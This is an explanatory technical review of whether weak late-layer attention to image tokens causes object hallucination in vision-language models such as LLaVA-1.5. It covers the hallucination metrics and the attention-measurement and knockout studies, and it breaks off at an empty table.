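# Weak late-layer attention to images as a cause of object hallucination in vision-language models

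## How a vision-language model reads an image and how object hallucination is measured

A vision-language model is a language model that receives an image along with text. A separate neural network, the vision encoder, turns the image into a list of vectors, and the language model uses those vectors and the user's words to write a caption or answer a question. Sometimes the model names an object that is not in the image, or says yes when a user asks whether such an object is there. Researchers call this error object hallucination. It matters most to people who cannot check the picture. In *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) point to visually impaired users, some of whom prefer a correct caption to a complete one.

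A widely repeated explanation for object hallucination is that the language model's deep layers give the image little weight, so the model predicts the next word from what usually comes next in text.

A user might ask a vision-language model to describe a photograph of a kitchen with a refrigerator, an oven, a sink, a chair and a bowl, but no microwave, and get a caption that puts a microwave on the counter. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* that models tend to answer "yes" when asked about a microwave in a picture of a kitchen with a refrigerator, because the two often appear together in training data.

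### From photograph to caption

Most experiments on this explanation use LLaVA-1.5, an open model built from a vision encoder, a projector and a language model (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023, *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*). Results on newer models appear below where researchers have published them.

The encoder is CLIP ViT-L, a network trained to match pictures with captions. It takes the kitchen photograph at 336 by 336 pixels and divides it into 24 rows of 24 patches, each 14 by 14 pixels. It outputs one vector per patch, 576 in all.

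The projector converts these vectors into the format of the language model's word vectors. In the first LLaVA, *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) used a single learned matrix for this step:

$$H_v = W \cdot Z_v$$

Here $Z_v$ is the encoder's output, $W$ is the matrix, and $H_v$ is the result, whose vectors have the same length as word vectors. LLaVA-1.5 uses a small two-layer network instead of the matrix. Each of the 576 output vectors is an image token.

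The language model is Vicuna, a chatbot model that existed before it was connected to an image encoder. The 7-billion-parameter version has 32 layers, compared with 24 in the encoder (*From One-to-One to Many-to-Many*, 2026). Vicuna needs no new components to process the image, because the image tokens behave like additional context tokens (*From Pixels to Prompts*, 2026). The input contains the opening of the prompt, the image tokens, the user's request and the words generated so far, in that order. *Paying More Attention to Image* (Liu, Zheng and Chen, 2024) reports 576 image tokens and 21 instruction tokens in LLaVA, so the image makes up most of the input at the start of a caption.

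InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 instead use learned queries to compress the encoder's output into fewer image tokens, and Fuyu-8B has no separate vision encoder. Attention summed over 576 image tokens in one model is therefore not directly comparable with attention summed over far fewer in another.

LLaVA-1.5's developers first trained the projector alone on about 558,000 image-caption pairs, then trained it together with the language model, Vicuna, on about 665,000 examples of instructions and answers. Vicuna had already learned which words go together from a much larger body of text. This produces a language prior, the tendency to predict a word from the preceding text and learned co-occurrence, whatever the image shows.

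A caption comes out one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Suppose the text so far is "A kitchen with a refrigerator, an oven and a sink. A". The language model computes a number, called a logit, for every entry in its vocabulary, and converts the logits into probabilities:

$$p(y \mid X_I, X_V, X_H) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{logit}(y \mid X_I, X_V, X_H)\big)$$

$X_I$ stands for the instruction, $X_V$ for the image tokens and $X_H$ for the text generated so far. If "microwave" has the highest probability, or if a random draw selects it, the model adds the word to $X_H$ and repeats the calculation for the next position until it produces an end marker.

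An invented object therefore becomes input for everything the model writes after it. Rohrbach and colleagues measured the effect on an older captioning model by comparing its usual captions with those it wrote when barred from naming objects not in the picture. After an invented word, the rest of the sentence differed 47.3% of the time.

### Attention scores, attention weights and the route from image to word

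Inside each layer of the language model, several attention heads run side by side. For the position where the next word will appear, a head computes a query vector $q$. Every token $j$ up to and including that position supplies a key vector $k_j$ and a value vector $v_j$. The head then calculates

$$s_j = \frac{q \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_m e^{s_m}}, \qquad o = \sum_j a_j v_j$$

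The attention score $s_j$ measures how well the query matches the key, scaled using $d_k$, the dimension of the key vectors. The softmax, the middle formula, turns the scores into attention weights $a_j$, which are positive and add up to 1. The output $o$ is the average of the value vectors, weighted by $a_j$. The visual attention share is the sum of $a_j$ over all image tokens in a stated layer or range of layers, usually averaged over the heads.

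Because the weights must add up to 1, the image's share also depends on the scores of all the other tokens. Suppose each of the 576 image tokens has a score of 0, each of 21 instruction tokens a score of 1, and the start-of-text token a score of 6. The image then receives 56% of the weight and the start-of-text token 39%. If the start-of-text token's score rises to 8 and the other scores stay the same, the image's share falls to 16%. Language models do give high attention to the start-of-text token, although it carries almost no content. Researchers call this kind of token an attention sink.

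Image content can reach the word being generated only through attention. The language model gets all its information about the picture from the image tokens, and the feed-forward network, the other main component of a layer, processes each position separately. With no attention to the image anywhere, "microwave" could come only from the text, which is why the explanation sounds plausible.

Image content can also reach a word indirectly. At layer 10, the position of the word "kitchen" may take in content from the image tokens, and at layer 25 the position of the next word may take that content from "kitchen". A position also carries its own vector from layer to layer, so what it picked up from the image at layer 12 can still be there at layer 25. In both cases, the visual attention share at layer 25 can be low even though image content still shapes the word. A token's contribution also depends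 on more than its attention weight. The head multiplies the weight by the token's value vector, so a small weight on a large value vector can contribute more than a large weight on a small one.

Researchers use the logit lens to see what a position represents partway through the network. It passes an intermediate hidden state through the model's output layer, which gives a score for each token in the vocabulary. In the kitchen example, applying it at layer 20 of 32 would show whether "microwave" already scores higher than "bowl".

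### Counting invented objects in captions

The standard count for captions is CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced in 2018. It comes in two versions:

$$\text{CHAIR-I} = \frac{\text{invented objects mentioned}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}, \qquad \text{CHAIR-S} = \frac{\text{captions with at least one invented object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

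Lower scores are better on both metrics. The images come from COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs with labels for 80 categories of object. A program splits the caption into words, makes them singular, and maps synonyms to categories, so that "player" counts as "person". It treats compounds as single terms, so that "hot dog" is not counted as a dog. Then it checks each category against COCO's labels and the objects that people mentioned in their own captions of the same picture. Rohrbach and colleagues found that using either source alone gave hallucination rates that were too high. COCO labels dining tables but not coffee tables, which people also call tables, and people's captions leave out many objects that the labels include.

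Here is a caption for the kitchen photograph: "A kitchen with a refrigerator, an oven and a sink. A microwave stands on the counter next to a kettle, and yellow curtains hang at the window." The kitchen has a counter and a window, but no kettle or curtains.

| Object in the caption | One of the 80 COCO categories? | In the photograph? | What CHAIR does with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| refrigerator, oven, sink | yes | yes | counts three correct objects |
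| microwave | yes | no | counts one invented object |
| counter, window | no | yes | ignores them |
| kettle, curtains | no | no | ignores them |

CHAIR counts four objects, one of them invented, so CHAIR-I is 1/4, or 25%. The invented object also puts the caption in the numerator of CHAIR-S. A person would count eight objects, three of them invented, or 37.5%. CHAIR misses the kettle and the curtains because they are outside its 80 categories. It also ignores wrong colours, numbers and positions. Bai and colleagues describe a successor, OpenCHAIR, in which a language model extracts the objects from the caption and judges them without a fixed list.

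A model can lower both figures by naming fewer objects. "A kitchen with a refrigerator" scores a perfect 0 on both. Many papers therefore also report object recall, the share of the objects in the image that the caption mentions. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) includes it to check that reducing hallucinations does not also make captions leave out real content. The photograph contains five COCO objects, of which the long caption names three, for a recall of 60%, and the short one names one, for 20%. Over the two captions together, CHAIR-S is 50% and CHAIR-I is 1/5, or 20%.

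CHAIR-S is especially sensitive to caption length. If each object mention had an independent 5% chance of being hallucinated, a caption with four objects would contain at least one hallucination 19% of the time, and a caption with fifteen objects 54% of the time. Rewording the prompt can be enough to lengthen captions and raise CHAIR-S. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, asked the first LLaVA to "Generate a short caption of the image" and measured a CHAIR-S of 32.7%. With "Provide a brief description of the given image", average caption length rose from 64 to 91 and CHAIR-S rose to 62.7%.

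Current evaluations usually prompt models to write long captions. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) follows the usual protocol, which uses the prompt "Please help me describe the image in detail" and allows up to 512 tokens. CHAIR-S scores from this protocol are not comparable to the 7.4% to 17.7% that Rohrbach and colleagues reported in 2018 for one-sentence captions.

### Yes/no questions: POPE

Li and colleagues took the instability of CHAIR as a reason to drop captions altogether. Their benchmark, POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), consists of questions of the form "Is there a chair in the image?" It uses 500 COCO images with more than three labelled objects each. Every image gets six questions, three about objects that are there and three about objects that are not. The questions about absent objects come in three versions, or splits:

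- The random split picks any absent object. For the kitchen, that could be a zebra.
- The popular split picks the absent objects that are most frequent in the whole dataset, such as a person.
- The adversarial split picks the absent objects that most often appear together with the objects in the picture, such as a microwave.

The popular and adversarial splits are based on Li and colleagues' finding that about half of the invented objects in an image's captions were among the ten most frequent COCO objects. A model with a strong language prior should do worst on the adversarial split. Liu and colleagues report that the 7B version of LLaVA-1.5 has F1 scores of 87.3 on the random split, 86.1 on the popular split and 84.2 on the adversarial split, which fits this expectation, though the differences are small.

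F1 combines precision, the share of the model's "yes" answers that are correct, with recall, the share of questions about objects in the image that the model answers "yes". A model that answers "yes" to every question has a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, which gives an F1 of 66.7. Li and colleagues found that MultiModal-GPT did this on the popular and adversarial splits. The first LLaVA came close, answering "yes" to 99.1% of the questions on the adversarial split, with an F1 of 67.0. So an improvement in F1 can mean that a model recognises objects better, or only that it answers "yes" less often.

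POPE scores vary less with prompt wording than CHAIR scores do. Across four rewordings of the prompt, LLaVA's F1 on POPE had a standard deviation of 0.78 points, against 3.22 for its CHAIR-I. It is less clear how well a model's POPE answers predict which objects it mentions unprompted. Li and colleagues found that InstructBLIP answered "no" about 1,303 objects, none of which appeared in its captions. This is weak evidence because its captions in the same paper were only about eight words long, so hardly any objects would appear in them anyway. MiniGPT-4, which writes much longer captions, answered "no" about 1,445 objects, five of which appeared in its captions.

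Later papers often use a larger version of POPE. *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025) runs it on COCO, A-OKVQA and GQA, for 27,000 questions in total. Others use only part of POPE, such as *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which tests on the 3,000 questions of the popular split. POPE scores from different papers may therefore be based on different sets of questions.

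### AMBER

AMBER covers both captions and questions. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *AMBER*, collected 1,004 images and labelled 337 categories of object in them, including background items such as floors and carpets, so it catches some of what CHAIR on COCO misses. The prompt for captions is "Describe this image." From each caption a program computes four figures:

- CHAIR, which is CHAIR-I for that one caption.
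- Cover, which is object recall.
- Hal, which is 1 if the caption contains any invented object and 0 otherwise. Its average over all captions corresponds to CHAIR-S.
- Cog, the share of mentioned objects that appear on a list of likely inventions, which annotators drew up for each picture.

AMBER computes CHAIR for each caption and averages the results, whereas the original formula pools the object mentions from all captions, so the two can differ on the same captions. The two kitchen captions above would score 12.5% under averaging and 20% under pooling.

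The other part of AMBER has more than 14,000 yes/no questions about whether objects exist, what attributes they have and whether two objects touch. Wang and colleagues compute precision and recall on the questions whose correct answer is "no", the reverse of POPE. The correct answer to every existence question is "no", so a model that always outputs "no" would get them all right. The combined AMBER Score is the average of 1 − CHAIR and F1. LLaVA-1.5, with a CHAIR of 7.8% and an F1 of 74.7%, scores 83.5.

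In the same data, the model with more complete captions was more likely to include an invented object in a caption. GPT-4V invented 4.6% of the objects it mentioned, and Qwen-VL invented 5.5%. Yet 30.7% of GPT-4V's captions contained an invention, against 23.6% of Qwen-VL's, because GPT-4V covered two thirds of the objects in the pictures and Qwen-VL covered half. When Wang and colleagues cut captions off at different lengths, both the share of objects covered (Cover) and the share of captions with an invention (Hal) rose with caption length.

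### The explanation as four claims

Arif, Dip and colleagues (2025), in *PAINT*, state the explanation plainly. In their view many hallucinations occur because the language model gives the image tokens less and less attention from one layer to the next, and their method raises the attention of selected image tokens to counter it. Behind that one sentence are four separate claims:

- Deep layers attend little to the image.
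- Invented objects receive less visual attention than real ones.
- A language prior fills the gap.
- Raising attention to the image removes the error because it repairs the cause.

Each of these claims can be true while another is false. If the deep layers attend little to the image for every word, including the correct "refrigerator" and the hallucinated "microwave", then low attention alone cannot explain why only one is wrong. If "microwave" does receive less visual attention, this may be because the image contains no microwave, and the low attention would then be a result of the error. The word "microwave" may also come from the image and not from the prior, for instance when the encoder's vectors for a bread bin resemble those for a microwave. An intervention on attention may lower CHAIR because it shortens the captions or makes the model name fewer objects.

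Papers also mix up two ways attention to the image can decline. PAINT describes a decline from layer 1 to layer 32 of the model for a single word. Bai and colleagues describe a decline over the length of the caption, as the growing text reduces the image's share of attention. The second kind would fit the finding that invented objects cluster in the middle and later parts of a caption, though Wang and colleagues, who report that pattern, suggest accumulating errors as the reason.

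A 2018 study by Rohrbach and colleagues gave an early reason for caution about the claim that weak attention to images causes object hallucination. They removed parts of a captioning model whose attention mechanism was a learned weighting of image regions. The full model put an invented object into 10.8% of its captions. The figure rose to 14.2% when a plain average replaced the learned weighting, and to 25.7% without the separate features for image regions. Most of the benefit came from having detailed information about the image, and much less from how the model weighted it. The study also found that models that hallucinated more made errors closer to the predictions of a text-only model, which supports the language prior as an explanation. Those captioners were small recurrent networks, so neither result transfers directly to a 32-layer transformer.

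## How much attention the deep layers give to the image

The claim that the deep layers attend little to the image is the easiest of the four to check, because anyone can run an open model and record its attention weights. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the claim is partly right. The last five of the 32 layers give the image little weight, but layers 20 to 27 attend more to the image than to the text when the model is about to write the name of an object. Papers also disagree because they use "attention to the image" for different quantities.

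### Different quantities with one name

Suppose the language model's input has 640 tokens: 576 image tokens, the start-of-text token and 63 other text tokens. The table gives invented attention weights at two layers, for the position where the next word will appear.

| | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| All 576 image tokens together | 60% | 15% |
| Start-of-text token | 30% | 65% |
| The 63 other text tokens together | 10% | 20% |
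| Average per image token | 0.10% | 0.03% |
| Average per other text token | 0.16% | 0.32% |

At layer A, the image receives 60% of the attention, but the average image token receives less than the average ordinary text token. A researcher could therefore correctly write that the image dominates layer A, based on total attention, or that the model favours text, based on attention per token. If attention were spread evenly, each token would receive 0.16% and the image 90%, so 60% is low by comparison.

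At layer B the image's total share of attention has fallen by three quarters, mostly because the start-of-text token has gained share. Excluding that token, the image still receives 43% of the attention. A low total share can therefore mean that the model is attending to the user's words and its own caption, or only that the start-of-text token has become a larger attention sink.

Some papers plot the attention scores before the softmax instead of the weights after it. These scores can't be compared directly across layers, because adding the same amount to every score at a layer leaves the weights unchanged. For example, if every image token scores 2 and every text token 3 at one layer, and they score −1 and 0 at a deeper layer, the image tokens' score falls by 3 but the image's total share of attention stays the same.

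The measured attention to the image also depends on how researchers combine the heads of a layer. If one head out of 32 gives the image 90% of its attention and the other 31 give it 5% each, the layer's average is about 8% and its maximum is 90%.

### The layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B

The idea that deep layers neglect the image comes partly from early work on making models faster. *An Image is Worth 1/2 Tokens After Layer 2* (2024) proposed discarding image tokens early in the network. It found that they make up most of the input but receive much less attention than the system prompt, the fixed text that opens the input. Its attention maps cover the first, a middle and the last layer. Attention spreads fairly evenly over the input in the shallow layer, but in the deep layers a few system-prompt tokens receive most of it. Researchers still cite this work for a general law, which *Buried in Textual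 Debt* (2026) calls well documented, that the image's share of attention is high in the first few layers and then falls sharply, until the deep layers attend almost entirely to text.

Arif and colleagues base their claim of "progressive weakening" on a similar figure, which plots attention scores before the softmax at layers 1, 16 and 32 of LLaVA-1.5. At layer 1 the scores are fairly even across image and text. At layer 16 they are higher for certain clusters of tokens, and at layer 32 a small group of mostly text tokens stands out while the image tokens fade. This is weak evidence for a steady decline, because the plot shows raw scores rather than shares of attention and skips every layer between 16 and 32.

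Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models*, measured all 32 layers. Their Visual Attention Ratio is the visual attention share of a single head. They had LLaVA-1.5-7B write detailed captions for 2,000 COCO images and averaged the ratio over 4,397 words for objects that were really in the pictures. It was high in layer 1, continuously high from layer 6 to layer 27, and low from layer 28 to layer 32. (They number the layers from 0. The numbers here start at 1.)

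Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Attention, Different Truths*, repeated this analysis with 500 COCO images and the prompt "Describe this image." For words that name objects, they found four stages. Attention to both the image and the text is high in layers 1 and 2. Text dominates in layers 3 to 19, and the image dominates in layers 20 to 27. Text dominates again in layers 28 to 32, which they interpret as the model arranging its answer into a grammatical sentence.

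| Layers of 32 | Arif and colleagues | Jiang and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | fairly even over image and text (layer 1) | high in layer 1 | high on image and text |
| 3–19 | favours certain clusters (layer 16) | high from layer 6 | text dominates, image relatively low |
| 20–27 | no layer shown | high | image dominates |
| 28–32 | a few text tokens stand out (layer 32) | low | text returns |

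The accounts agree about the early and late layers, and the two that cover every layer both place the late drop in attention to the image after layer 27. In these fuller profiles, attention seems to rise and then fall. Arif and colleagues interpreted the pattern as a steady decline, but they did not plot the layers where attention rises.

Jiang and colleagues describe attention to the image in layers 6 to 19 as high, while Wang and colleagues call it relatively low. Much of this difference may be wording. The supplement to *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models* reports that the image's share of attention for real objects sums to 1.70 over these 14 layers, an average of 12% per layer. That is well above zero but low for 576 image tokens, which would receive over 80% of the attention if it were spread evenly over an input of 700 tokens. Jiang and colleagues also plot each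 head separately, so a few heads with very high ratios can make a layer's attention to the image look high when its average is modest.

Wang and colleagues' four stages apply only to words that name objects. All other words attend very little to the image after the first one or two layers. The difference is large enough that their method identifies the object words in a caption by applying a threshold to attention to the image in layers 20 to 27.

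Only three of the ten words in "A microwave stands on the counter next to a kettle" name objects, so averaging attention over all ten would largely hide the rise in layers 20 to 27. This probably explains why *MINT* (2025) reports attention mostly on the image in layer 1, mostly on the question in layer 2, and almost none on the image from layer 3 onwards. Its figures come from responses of at most 20 tokens, most of which would be articles, verbs and other words that do not name objects.

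*Look on Demand* (2026) measures attention only at the first token of the answer, on questions from the ScienceQA benchmark. In LLaVA-1.6-7B, which also has 32 layers, the image receives more total attention than the text only in the early layers, and the text receives more attention per token in most layers. The choice of word may also matter here, because the first token of an answer to a science question will seldom name an object in the picture.

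### Other models

LLaVA-1.5-13B has much the same profile as the 7B version, according to Jiang and colleagues' supplement. Shikra, a model of the same generation, gives the image a very high share of its attention at nearly all layers. For real objects, the share averages 53% over layers 4 to 14, more than four times the figure for LLaVA-1.5-7B in its comparable layers. Yet in the same experiment Shikra produced 1,794 invented object words and 4,263 real ones, almost exactly LLaVA's proportion. At least in comparisons between models, a high rate of hallucination therefore does not require a low visual attention share.

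In MiniGPT-4, the image receives an average of 19% of attention over layers 4 to 15, with only 32 image tokens. This is about 0.6% per token, nearly 30 times the 0.02% in LLaVA-1.5-7B, although the two models' total shares look similar. Neither Shikra nor MiniGPT-4 has LLaVA's high attention to the image in layer 1, so the high starting point of the supposed decay is not a general feature of these models.

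Attention to the image also peaks in the middle layers of newer models. *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (Sammani and Deligiannis, 2026) maps this attention in Qwen3-VL-4B, which has 36 layers, and Qwen3-VL-32B as they solve reasoning problems about images. In both models, it is much weaker in the early and last layers than in the middle ones. The maps show only the most attentive head in each layer, not the layer's average. But if the most attentive head is weak, all the others are too, which strengthens the result for the last layers. *Counting Circuits* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL-8B, where the heads that matter most for counting objects are mainly in the middle layers and also attend most strongly to the image.

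Attention per image token can rise with depth. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) measured attention in six models (LLaVA-7B and 13B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 32B, Gemma3-4B and 27B) on four sets of questions about images. Early layers attended mainly to text tokens, and deeper layers shifted towards image tokens. This is compatible with the result for LLaVA-1.6-7B in *Look on Demand*, because attention per image token can rise and still stay below attention per text token. The Qwen models compress the image into fewer tokens, and *Look on Demand* notes that their attention patterns may partly depend on this.

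Further training can also change the profile. In *P²-DPO* (2026), fine-tuning a 32-layer model on preferred and rejected answers raised the image's share of attention at layer 31 from 10.6% to 12.8%. Even the higher share is small next to the image's share of the input, but a nearly final layer can still give the image a tenth of its attention. In *Paying More Attention to Visual Tokens in Self-Evolving Large Multimodal Models* (2026), another training method raised the share in Qwen3-VL-2B and 4B, mostly in the middle and late layers.

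### Depth and response length

Attention to the image also declines within individual layers as the response gets longer, which is separate from the differences across depth described above. *v1* (2025) shows this with TVC-7B, which had to write a phrase identifying one region of a picture. At each of the three layers examined (2, 14 and 27), total attention to the image fell steadily as the model wrote.

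In *IKOD*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2025) measured the same decline in captions from eight models, including Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3. They divided each caption into 20 equal parts and averaged the image's share of attention over all layers and heads. From the first part to the last, this share fell by 53% in InternVL3 and by 80% in LLaVA-OneVision, with most of the other models in between. It fell by only 26% in InstructBLIP, which has 32 image tokens. Depending on the model, 91.1% to 99.5% of heads gave the image less attention in the last fifth of the caption than in the first.

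These percentages are relative, and the change in absolute shares looks smaller. Averaged over the eight models, the image received 17.9% of the attention early in the caption and 13.8% in the second half. The difference between the two measures suggests that much of the fall happens in the first few words.

Yang and colleagues attribute the decline to the arithmetic of the softmax. For a single head, the image's share is

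$$S = \frac{A_I}{A_I + B + A_P}$$

where $A_I$ is the sum of $e^{s_j}$ over the image tokens, $A_P$ is the same sum over the text that follows the image, and $B$ covers the remaining tokens. Every word the model writes adds a positive term to $A_P$, while $A_I$ gains nothing. Suppose the image tokens contribute 20 and everything else 80 when the caption starts, which gives the image 20%. After 200 more tokens, each contributing 0.2, the share is 20/140, or 14%, although no image token's score has changed.

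This derivation holds for a fixed query, but every position has its own query, which may match the image better or worse than the previous one. An object word late in a caption can still attend strongly to the image. So dilution explains the downward trend, but it doesn't determine what share of its attention any particular word gives to the image.

In long answers to reasoning problems, Sammani and Deligiannis similarly found that attention to the image peaks within the first few tens of generated tokens and then declines. This held for all eight models they tested, from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL-3.5 and Molmo2 families. *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern on WeMath, a benchmark of visual mathematics problems.

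The two declines would affect hallucination differently. Weak attention in the last layers affects the third word of a caption as much as the hundredth. Dilution mostly affects long captions, where it coincides with other changes, such as the model running out of obvious objects to mention. Invented objects tend to come later in a caption, so dilution and these other changes complicate any comparison with real ones. Average attention over a whole caption also depends on the caption's length, so two papers can report different profiles for the same model only because one asked for longer descriptions.

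### Image tokens that act as sinks

The total share of attention given to the image counts attention to a microwave-shaped patch of a photograph the same as attention to empty wall. Some of that attention goes to image tokens that attract it whatever the user asks. *See What You Are Told* (2025) calls them irrelevant visual tokens. Their hidden states have extremely large values in a few dimensions, the same ones as in the start-of-text token, which links them to the attention sinks known from ordinary language models.

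Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, looked for attention sinks in ten newer models. They counted an image token as a sink if it lay outside the object the question asked about and received at least 100 times the attention it would get if attention were spread evenly over the image. They measured attention from the words of the question, not from a generated caption. At the layer where sinks were strongest, about four image tokens in Qwen3-VL-8B received 66% of the attention to the image. Sinks received 24% in InternVL3.5-8B and only 2% in InternVL3-8B. The two InternVL models share a vision encoder but have different language models, which suggests that the language model largely determines whether image tokens become sinks.

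To find out what turns an image token into a sink, Zhang and colleagues compared its key vector with that of the text sink, the text token that receives the most attention:

$$\tilde{c}_j = \frac{\langle k_j - \bar{k},\; k_{t^*} - \bar{k}\rangle}{\lVert k_j - \bar{k}\rVert\,\lVert k_{t^*} - \bar{k}\rVert}$$

Here $k_j$ is the key of image token $j$, $k_{t^*}$ is the key of the text sink and $\bar{k}$ is the average key of all image tokens. The result is close to 1 when the image token's key points in the same direction as the text sink's key, relative to the average. In models whose layers can attend to the whole input, it was 0.95 to 1.00 for the typical sink and near 0 for other image tokens. When Zhang and colleagues gave eight randomly chosen image tokens the text sink's key, those tokens received 91% to 97% of the attention within the image. Earlier work had used the size of the hidden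 state to find sinks, but this identified them in only some model families.

They then edited the sinks' keys to remove this alignment. The freed attention went back to the text sink, not to the rest of the image. In the four models with strong sinks and full attention, the text sink's share of the question's attention rose by 10 to 21 percentage points. Accuracy changed by at most three points, and the probabilities for the first answer token barely changed. So up to a fifth of the question's attention had counted as attention to the image but hardly affected the answers, because a sink's value vector passes on almost no content, however large its weight. Gemma-4 is an exception, because most of its layers can attend only to a limited stretch of the input and often cannot reach the text sink. Image tokens act as sinks there instead, and they do contribute content.

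Image sinks inflate the visual attention share at some layers and the text sink lowers it at others, which can distort comparisons. In seven of the ten models, one text token held between 40% and 65% of the question's attention, averaged over the layers Zhang and colleagues examined.

Attention to the relevant object can also change across layers differently from attention to the whole image. In *Cross-Layer Vision Smoothing*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked LLaVA-7B whether the woman in a picture was wearing a black shirt. The model attended to the woman and the shirt at layer 14 but hardly at all afterwards. In layer 1, its attention leaned towards the bottom of the image, which they attribute to those patches coming last in the image sequence. The high share in layer 1 is therefore a poor baseline, since the model may not yet be attending to anything in particular. Wang and colleagues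 found attention settling on specific regions later, in layers 20 to 27, but for words in a caption rather than a yes/no question.

### Why attention weights are not influence

Even a perfectly measured share would not tell us how much the image contributed to a word, because image content can also arrive through the text positions. Fazli, Wei and Zhu (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models via Adaptive Attention Calibration*, criticise earlier work on hallucination for drawing conclusions from raw weights in individual layers. They use relevancy maps instead, which trace each input token's contribution through all the layers to the output. The image's part in producing a word is then

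$$R_{\text{rel}} = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{image}} R_i}{\sum_{j \in \text{all tokens}} R_j}$$

where $R_j$ is the estimated influence of token $j$ on that word. In InstructBLIP's captions of AMBER images, this ratio also fell as the captions grew longer, so the decline over response length does not depend on using raw weights. When they gave the model a plain black picture, fewer than 10% of the image tokens accounted for more than half of the image's relevancy. With 32 image tokens, that means three at most.

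The layers that attend most to the image may not be the ones that most influence the answer. *Counting Circuits* reports that in LLaVA-1.5-7B, the heads that put the most weight on image tokens are in the first layer, but the layers that matter most for counting objects are 14 and 22. It identifies those layers by changing activations inside the model and checking how the answer changes. Sammani and Deligiannis also go beyond attention maps, deleting all the image tokens from a chosen layer onwards and measuring how much accuracy the model loses.

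## What the deep layers still need from the image

Low attention to the image in the last layers is a fault only if those layers still need information from it. Researchers interpret the low attention in two ways. On the neglect reading, the late layers use too little of the image, so the model relies on its language prior. *One Token, Two Fates* (Fa, Duan and colleagues, 2026) gives a recent version of this reading, in which the visual signal weakens as the model writes and the prior takes over. On the completed-transfer reading, earlier layers have already moved the relevant image content into the text positions, so the late layers have little left to retrieve. Low attention at layer 30 of 32 would then be normal even when the model correctly names a refrigerator.

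Attention weights would be low under either reading, so they can't show which is correct. A more direct test is to block the late layers' access to the image and see whether the captions change.

### How attention knockout works

Attention knockout blocks attention between chosen tokens in chosen layers. An experiment has four steps:

1. Run the model normally and keep its output.
2. Choose which tokens to hide, which positions may no longer attend to them, and in which layers.
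3. In those layers, add $-\infty$ to the attention scores of the hidden tokens before the softmax.
4. Run the model again and compare the two outputs.

With the mask $m_j$, which is $-\infty$ for hidden tokens and 0 for all others, the attention weights become

$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j + m_j}}{\sum_i e^{s_i + m_i}}$$

Since $e^{-\infty} = 0$, hidden tokens get a weight of exactly 0 and the remaining weights scale up to add to 1. If the image has 15% of the attention at some layer, the start-of-text token 65% and the other text 20%, the knockout raises the start-of-text token to 76% and the other text to 24%. The knockout therefore increases attention to the text as well as removing the image.

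A knockout that starts at layer 20 leaves in place any information the text positions received from the image in layers 1 to 19, so it can test whether the transfer is complete by then.

### Captions without direct access to the image

Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024), in *What's in the Image?*, applied knockout to InternVL2-76B, an open model whose language model has 80 layers. They gave it 80 COCO photographs with the prompt "describe the image" and blocked attention in three ways:

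- The generated words cannot attend to the image tokens. Image content can reach the caption only through the words of the prompt.
- The prompt words cannot attend to the image tokens. The generated words still can.
- Neither can attend to the image tokens.

GPT-4 listed the physical objects in the normal caption and in the knockout caption, then matched the two lists. The F1 score measures how well the lists agree. It reaches only about 0.8 even when a knockout does almost nothing, because GPT-4 does not identify objects consistently.

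When Kaduri and colleagues blocked the generated words from attending to the image in all 80 layers, F1 was 0.4. The captions still named the main objects but lost details. For an image of a cat in a bathroom sink, the caption mentioned the cat and the sink but left out the tap, mouthwash and toothpaste. Some captions also added objects that weren't there, such as a black cap on an officer who wore a white one. So the prompt words had stored a rough description of the image, although "describe the image" contains no information about its content. The prompt words make up less than 5% of the input but receive over 60% of the generated words' attention.

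Blocking attention from the prompt words to the image instead reduced F1 to 0, even though every generated word could still attend to the image. InternVL2 replied that it could not describe images. Some of the drop may therefore come from refusals rather than an inability to use the image, since a prompt without any image content resembles a request with no picture attached. LLaVA-1.5-7B did not refuse under the same block, but it described a photograph of a marine looking at his phone as a person in a tie in front of a computer screen.

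Kaduri and colleagues then varied the layer at which blocking started. F1 rose steeply as the start moved from layer 20 to layer 40, and blocking that started after layer 40 hardly changed it in any of the three configurations. They also blocked every layer except 20 to 40. F1 was between 0.75 and 0.81, close to the ceiling, even when neither the prompt nor the generated words could attend to the image in any other layer. For these captions, direct attention to the image was unnecessary in the second half of the network.

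### Where the transfer happens in other models

The appendix to *What's in the Image?* repeats the experiments on LLaVA-1.5-7B, with similar results.

Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Tracing of Object Representations in Large Vision Language Models*, approached the question from the other side. They asked LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen-VL-Chat whether an object was in a photograph when it was, added noise to the photograph until the probability of "yes" fell, and then restored one internal component at a time from the clean run. The recovery rate is

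$$RR = \frac{P_{\text{patched}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}}{P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

where each $P$ is the probability of "yes" in the run with the restored component, the noisy run or the clean run. A value near 1 means that the component alone brings the answer back.

In *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) used knockout on the 64-layer Qwen2.5-VL-32B as it counted objects in synthetic scenes and real photographs. They blocked the question and the answer separately.

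| Model and task | Layers that matter |
|---|---|
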